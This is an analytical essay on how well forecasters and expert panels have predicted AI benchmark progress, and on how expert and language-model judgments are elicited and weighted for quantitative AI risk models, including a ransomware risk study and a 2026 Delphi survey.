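Some forecasters did much better in the second year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares the predictions he registered in July 2022 with those of other forecasters. The MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of his distribution for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed MMLU by a wide margin, even though their forecasts closed a month after his. The improvement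 therefore came mainly from people who had not been in the first contest, so it is poor evidence that forecasters learned much from a year of feedback.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts from another tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments), and Hypermind last. The other tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to judge its entrants against Metaculus's forecasts from August 2023. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts', whereas each group's own forecast implied a chance of about 5%.

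On MATH, Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed Steinhardt's 95th percentile. He attributed this mainly to having practised calibration more, since most novices don't realize how wide a 95% interval has to be. That is plausible, but he was assessing his own skill, and his resolved forecasts covered only two benchmarks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The 169 participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate (Forecasting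 Research Institute, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
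| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were clearly more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than both groups, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

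The climate technology results suggest one reason why the experts' advantage on AI disappeared. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

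Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, so it can't help when nearly everyone expects too little progress.

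Tournament organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run risk estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Good forecasters may have no shared view of the long run, or the data may be too noisy to show a real link. Suppose luck on the 38 questions accounted for three quarters of the variation in accuracy scores. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so it would be barely detectable.

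The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

A group that follows AI closely did better over a shorter period. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. About three quarters had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, which is much earlier than most surveys of researchers suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

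| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
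| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of the gap. The three companies' actual revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

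Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. However, three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

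On the weapons question, many respondents did not expect AI to give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI links this to a study from earlier in 2025 in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated such help. In that study, most experts did not expect AI to match a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an existing model already had. Wider intervals would have made the forecasts less wrong, but the main problem was that the experts lacked up-to-date test results.

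People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey as people who expected it later. As in the XPT, accuracy over a year or two did not show whose long-run view was right.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed one panel about AI every month, which gives forecasters a chance to update their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

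In the fourth survey, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

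That conclusion rests on only 15 problems in the hard section, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the experts had expected about two. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a real success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best result of any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The forecast was too low, but the gap between 14% and 33% exaggerates how much the models had improved.

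In spring 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. At the experts' median, the horizon would double about every seven months.

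The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two medians. The question doesn't resolve until the end of the year, but these forecasts left very little room for progress in the remaining seven months.

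A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the early forecasts to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's uncertainty. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Finding out which experts are well calibrated requires scoring each one individually.

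The white paper misreported one of the panel's best-known figures as a probability. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* drew attention to the problem. Panelists would answer 30% whether they were certain that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario or thought that share only slightly more likely than not. The institute has since corrected its wording, according to a comment on its post *Introducing LEAP*.

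### Predictions that ran ahead of events

People have also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become far more capable than humans. In early 2026 its authors graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the quantities they could measure had been roughly two thirds as fast as the scenario predicted, but that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

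*AI 2027* describes one possible course of events without giving its probability, so a mismatch with actual events doesn't show that its authors were miscalibrated. Epoch AI notes that the median date for AGI given by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, was around 2031, several years later than in the scenario. Readers who treated the scenario as a central forecast expected faster progress than he did.

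The AI Digest's respondents overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when it was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, but an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 makes this explanation more plausible. Of the 500 problems, OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still have scored only about 84%. The respondents may therefore have judged the models' ability correctly but not accounted for the faulty tests.

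Forecasts of AI's practical effects have been too high in some cases and too low in others. The same respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, and software developers have overestimated how much AI tools speed up their own work.

### Whether the misses show miscalibration

The superforecasters' miss on the olympiad is weak evidence of poor calibration by itself, because a calibrated person who gives 2.3% to each of 50 independent events has a 69% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. A result above a median forecast is even weaker evidence, since half of all results should be above the median. Four of the five benchmark scores in the AI Digest survey were above the median forecast, but if each score independently had a 50% chance of being above it, at least four would be 19% of the time.

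The four AI outcomes from the XPT look more damaging. Suppose each figure in the table is the probability that a group gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. For a calibrated forecaster such figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and would average 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would be

(4 × 0.097)⁴ / 4! ≈ 0.001,

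or one in a thousand. For the experts' 24.6% the chance would be about 4%.

But the outcomes were not independent. In June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training in mathematics held the record on MATH, so anyone who failed to foresee GPT-4 was bound to be wrong about both. Epoch AI likewise found that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability.

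In the extreme case, if one cause determined all four XPT outcomes, they would count as a single observation. A calibrated forecaster would then do as badly as the superforecasters about one time in ten, and as badly as the experts about one time in four. The true probabilities are somewhere between the results of the two calculations. The institute also chose to highlight these four outcomes from a larger set of AI questions. If it picked them because they were surprising, the evidence is even weaker.

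A standard formula shows how quickly correlation uses up a record. If *n* outcomes all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, they carry as much information about a forecaster's average error as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty benchmarks are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of benchmarks is ever worth more than two. The Israeli students' forecasts about President Nixon's visits had the same weakness.

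Forecasts from more years are more useful for judging accuracy than forecasts on more benchmarks, provided that people update their forecasts in between. The record across years is short and mixed. Hypermind's forecasts were far too low in 2022 and partly too low in 2023, when those from Metaculus and Steinhardt were about right. The AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks for 2025, and the expert panel was too low on programming a few weeks later. The evidence that superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in 2022 is fairly strong, since they were further off than the experts on all four outcomes. The evidence for the broader claim that people systematically underestimate AI progress is much weaker. Groups that follow the field closely have sometimes avoided underestimating it, although they may have done well because people with good forecasts are more likely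 to volunteer them.

Correlation between errors is less of an excuse for inaccurate forecasts when someone has to act on them. A company might use forecasts to schedule ten safeguards, each to be ready before a different capability arrives. If the forecasts share a cause of error, all ten safeguards may turn out to be late in the same year.

### How the wording of a question changes the date

The most widely quoted AI forecasts concern events that are still far off, so nobody can score them yet. It is still possible to check whether they are consistent with each other. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another concerns the full automation of labour. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert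 Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines this as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates at which researchers collectively gave each a 50% chance are very different:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its invitation list.

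An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of occupations must therefore be at least as likely by any given date as automation of every task. Yet researchers forecast it later, by 56 years in the latest survey. Different people can answer the two questions, so no individual has necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two sets of answers can't both be calibrated. If machines become able to perform every task in about 2042, the forecast for occupations will be far too late. Katja Grace and colleagues, who reported the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), could not explain the gap.

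*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, suggests that full automation takes longer because it also requires economic deployment. That would be a sensible reason for a later date, but AI Impacts asked what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. Respondents may have considered adoption anyway. "Every occupation" may also bring to mind particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, that are hard to imagine without people.

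Forecasts of the same event also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and others for the probability that it will happen within a fixed number of years. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent asked for a year gave a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song within ten years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave 27.5%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years for a single definition, though asking for a probability does not always produce later dates.

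Suppose the two versions differed in this way across 100 tasks. If 50 of the tasks were feasible after ten years, the people who said 50% would be calibrated and those who said 27.5% would be far too low. If only 27 or 28 were feasible, those who said 27.5% would be calibrated and those who said 50% would be far too high. If 40 were feasible, both groups would be wrong. At most one wording can produce calibrated answers, and a single event such as the arrival of human-level AI can't show which one does, if either.

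It is reasonable to combine the answers to differently worded questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 survey's questions about tasks and occupations. The forum post *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reports the result as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the separate forecasts' Brier scores, so pooling limits the error from relying on the wrong wording, though it doesn't make the pooled forecast calibrated.

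Some of the surveys' forecasts can now be checked. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible for AI. The median forecasts implied that about nine would be done by February 2023, and AI systems had done ten, though the count required some subjective judgments. The researchers were well calibrated on average, but they were not good at predicting which tasks AI would do first. Their Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.215 they would have scored by giving every task a 31% chance. They gave a 90% chance that AI could beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within six years. No system had publicly done so by then, although perhaps no leading laboratory had tried very hard.

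That count used only the answers to the question about years. Other respondents gave probabilities for ten years ahead, and that period ended in 2026, so a researcher could now score the answers to both wordings on the same tasks.

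## How specialists' probabilities are gathered for AI risk estimates

Estimates of the harm AI will cause usually come from specialists, because there are few records of past harm to work from. These estimates are much harder to check than forecasts about benchmarks, which researchers can score within a year or two. Formal procedures for questioning specialists, known as expert elicitation, are designed to limit their biases and combine their answers. Some also test the specialists' calibration, but the main AI studies so far have done little of this.

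### Why risk models need expert judgment

A risk model breaks a harm into steps and puts a number on each. For a cyberattack, these numbers would ideally come from records of how often attackers succeed at each step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, explain why such records are rare. Attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can only report the attacks they noticed. An analyst may therefore know roughly how many attacks succeeded but not how many failed, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate.

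Measuring what AI adds is even harder. The standard databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI played a part, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts. As more attackers adopt AI, there will also be fewer attacks without it to compare against.

Experiments can fill some of these gaps. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with AI and another attempts it without. But these studies are expensive, and nobody can recruit a government's best hackers to break into a real target. The studies also measure only existing models, while a company deciding on safeguards wants to know about the next model.

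Murray and colleagues therefore rely on experts, as nuclear safety analysts have long done. But Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgments without data to start from.

### The IDEA protocol

The cyber-risk study used a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the steps:

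1. Investigate: each expert reads the risk model and the background material, estimates every quantity alone and writes down the reasons.
2. Discuss: the organizers collect the first estimates, and the group talks through the ones on which it disagrees most.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second, private estimate. Nobody has to agree with the group or change their mind.
4. Aggregate: the organizers combine the second estimates.

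For each quantity, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

Experts can be asked to choose a range first and then say how confident they are that it contains the true value. This is meant to reduce overconfidence compared with asking for a 90% or 98% range, as Alpert and Raiffa did with their students. It may well help, but an expert who reports 90% confidence in ranges that contain the true value only half the time is still badly overconfident.

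The organizers then have to make the ranges comparable. In a standard guide to IDEA published in 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues do this by stretching the ranges. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, we multiply each distance from the best guess by 90/60, which gives 5 to 50. If the same expert had claimed 90% confidence, the range would have stayed at 10 to 40. Murray and colleagues instead fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, but higher stated confidence still produces a narrower distribution. With either method, if the expert is overconfident, the risk model will use a range or distribution that is too narrow.

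### The cyber-risk models of December 2025

Murray and colleagues built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. In each, the expected annual damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

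The model starts from a baseline without AI. For example, the team estimated a 50% chance, with a range from 20% to 90%, that attackers run their own code on a victim's machines, and noted that the source material was weak.

To test whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline figures, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. When the team raised the 50% above to 85%, for example, he suggested 60%. But the team had warned him that some figures might be false, and the changes were large, from 20 to 65 percentage points. A single reviewer who catches errors that large might still miss a 10-point error.

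The nine experts then estimated how AI would change the factors, using tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people for finding them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each task, the experts had to imagine an AI model that could solve it more than nine times out of ten but couldn't solve harder tasks that reliably. They then estimated each factor for attackers with full access to that model. The team encouraged them to consider what else such a model could probably do, not only the skill the task tested.

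Each expert had to make 50 judgments, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. Each judgment required four numbers, for a total of 200 in each of the two rounds.

The experts' answers map benchmark results to risk. An analyst finds the hardest task that a real model can solve and looks up the corresponding estimates. The mapping doesn't go out of date each time a company releases a better model, which is useful when the best Cybench score can rise from 35% to 82% within a year. However, models don't all solve tasks in the same order, so choosing which estimates apply to a model takes some judgment. The link between solving a competition task and robbing a business also depends entirely on the experts' opinions, because no data connects the two.

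To combine the estimates, a computer picks one of the nine experts at random, each with equal probability, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times.

Murray and colleagues write in their methodology paper that experts received "simple calibration exercises" and advice on good forecasting, and that superforecasters questioned the experts' reasoning. They don't describe the exercises or report any scores, so we can't tell whether these experts' 90% ranges contain the truth close to 90% of the time.

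The team checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so the tendency to give wider ranges when further from the average was strong in some experts and almost absent in others.

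This check measures agreement with the group more than calibration. If eight experts are wrong and the ninth is right, her narrow ranges count against her. The check also leaves out how confident experts were in their ranges, so it treats a range held with 60% confidence the same as an equally wide one held with 95%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't compare the experts' answers with the truth, and that all the experts might be far from it.

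The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, and it compounds when estimates are multiplied. If one expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack are each three times another's, their estimates of total damage differ by a factor of 27.

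Even when every expert has an equal chance of selection, one extreme estimate can strongly affect the average. Suppose eight experts think AI will double the damage and a ninth thinks it will multiply it by 50. The average is a 7.3-fold increase, more than three times what eight of the nine believe. Something similar may have happened in the ransomware model, where a few very high values must have pulled the average total risk above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

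Two answers looked inconsistent. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI made attackers much worse off. That expert had probably overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, which could make sense if the expert thought AI made no difference to that factor, but everyone else's estimates tended to rise with difficulty. Checks like these can catch careless answers, but they can't show whether the expert who expects a 50-fold increase is better or worse calibrated than the other eight, which may matter most for the total.

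### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to test experts' judgment is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Experts answer seed questions alongside the real ones. The organizers already know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, and give more weight to the experts who did well on them.

Experts usually state three values for each quantity: a 5% point, a 50% point and a 95% point. The true value should fall below the first 5% of the time, between the first and second 45% of the time, between the second and third 45% of the time, and above the third 5% of the time. If *pᵢ* is the expected share for each of these four ranges, *sᵢ* is the share of seed answers that actually fell there, and *N* is the number of seed questions, the test statistic is

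2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. For a large number of independent questions, it comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is 1 if the shares match exactly and approaches 0 as the mismatch grows.

Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions and five true values fall in each range, where we would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1. The statistic is

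2 × 20 × [2 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) + 2 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45)] ≈ 20.4,

and the score is about 0.00014. A calibrated expert would do this badly about once in 7,000 attempts. Milder overconfidence costs much less:

| True values in the four ranges | Share between the 5% and 95% points | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 70% | 6.1 | 0.10 |
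| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 60% | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

These scores are approximate, since the chi-squared distribution is a rough guide when we expect only one answer in each of the outer ranges.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore added an information score, which is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. The organizers choose the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

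Calibration usually dominates the weights, because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands while information scores vary much less. If two experts are equally informative, the expert in the second row of the table gets about 4,500 times the weight of the expert in the last row. The combined estimate of a nine-person panel can easily end up depending on two or three people.

### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

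Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies from the previous decade. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and judge the result. Like the recalibrated Brier score earlier, this is an easy test because the weights were fitted to those answers.

They therefore also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and judged the result on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur less than one time in a thousand. The advantage came from information, since the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative but had calibration scores about a quarter lower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a disaster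 may reasonably prefer equal weights.

Robert Clemen had found weaker results for performance weights in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine. If the methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in nine or more about 21% of the time. His test was somewhat unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong increases that expert's weight for the test on that question.

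Luck also affects the weights, since many studies use only about ten seed questions. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance that three or more of ten answers will fall outside her 90% ranges. If errors are independent, a panel of nine such experts has a 48% chance of including at least one with three or more misses. An expert with three misses gets a calibration score of at most 0.31, while an equally good colleague with one miss can score 0.68.

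Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised a more basic objection in 2015, arguing that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits because the relevant expertise is so hard to measure. Someone who knows last year's ransomware statistics might be no better than others at judging what a future AI model would do for criminals. The evidence favors performance weights when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones, but the objection is hard to answer for AI.

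### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study run between September and November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered and read their reasons.

The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy violations to weapons. Each rated the severity of only the risks in their own areas of expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic), rather than giving a best guess and a range as in IDEA. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This format lets experts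 show that they think an outcome will probably be mild but has a 10% chance of being disastrous, which a single severity rating would hide.

The average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments took no additional measures. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, had the highest average, at 21.5%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

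The study did not include seed questions or any other test of calibration. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that their panelists are specialists in AI risk without a forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

The study's 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It is not evidence that the average is accurate. With a panel 100 times larger, the interval would have been about one percentage point wide, but the average could still have been wrong by a factor of five.

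The 24 figures are also difficult to combine. If the risks were independent, the figures would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years. If the catastrophes all happened together or not at all, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high combined probability, because they did not ask about it and the risks are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

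Someone could score these forecasts in 2030, since every risk will by then have caused some level of harm. Scoring would require agreement on how much of that harm AI caused. The 24 outcomes would also amount to a small sample, because one bad cyberattack could decide several of them.

### Why AI risk lacks good seed questions

A good seed question has an answer that the organizers know and the experts don't, and it calls for the same kind of judgment as the real question. No AI catastrophes have happened, so organizers can't base seed questions on past ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to test it against, but the model is meant to help avoid those outcomes.

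Smaller incidents are a possible substitute, but the workshop participants noted that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. If one source estimates the cost of an attack at $10 million and another at $100 million, the organizers don't know the answer to the seed question and might give less weight to the expert who was right.

Many of the real questions are also hypothetical. The ransomware experts estimated what criminals could do with a model that solves a particular task. By the time criminals use such a model, their targets may have better defenses, in which case the results won't match the situation the experts were asked to imagine.

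Weighting experts by their accuracy on questions with clear answers, such as benchmark scores or last year's crime figures, might favor some of them for skills that have little to do with estimating AI risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk.

The most promising seed questions are probably about the results of uplift studies, and Murray and colleagues hope to register experts' predictions of these results in advance. An expert might predict, for instance, how much access to a certain model increases the share of novices who complete an attack. This is close to the judgments that the risk models need, and the result is known within months. Such checks can expose poor forecasts, as in 2025, when biology experts failed to foresee how well an existing model would do on a laboratory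 test.

However, few of these studies exist, and those that do often test similar models. Their results are probably correlated, like scores on related benchmarks, so forecasts of ten uplift studies might provide less evidence about an expert's accuracy than forecasts on two unrelated questions.

Reports from security companies are another possible source. One of the risk models implies that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, criminals will launch many more attacks in which they both lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice, so something in the model is probably wrong if it doesn't appear. An increase might have another cause than AI, though, because criminals and AI models both change from month to month.

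Until better tests exist, analysts can look for conclusions that don't depend on anyone's exact calibration. If a tenfold change in one estimate barely affects the total, an error in that estimate matters little. Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing several risk models, which might give different figures for the annual damage but show that the same safeguard would prevent most of it. If every expert overestimates the number of attackers threefold, the ranking of the safeguards may still be right, but that doesn't help a company that has to decide whether a risk is above 1%.

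### Language models as simulated experts

A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field. For the other eight cyber-risk models, Murray and colleagues therefore replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five personas, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defenses by attacking them. The methodology paper's instructions to the model include a statement that it has been overconfident in the past. A human specialist checked the estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

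The team compared simulated and human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

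The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because both groups knew the baseline and most estimates had to lie between it and 100%. If attackers already succeed at a step 70% of the time, two people who expect AI to help can't differ by more than 30 percentage points, even if neither knows anything about the subject. Quantities have no such limit, and the two groups' estimates of them were far apart.

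The simulated experts also sometimes mistakenly estimated that a model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although the instructions said that it could solve all the easier tasks too. They disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, but five personas of one language model probably share most of their errors, so this may not be a sign of real agreement.

In two of the nine cyber-risk models, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI reduces the expected damage. One reason they gave was that unreliable tools could get in an attacker's way. The other was a side effect of how they stated uncertainty. The team calculated the average of a quantity as

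(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 10, a range from 1 to 100, and an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert then puts the most likely value with AI at 11, with a range from 8 to 14, the average is 11. The most likely value rises by 10%, but the average falls by more than half because the long upper tail is missing. An overly narrow range can therefore make AI appear to protect people.

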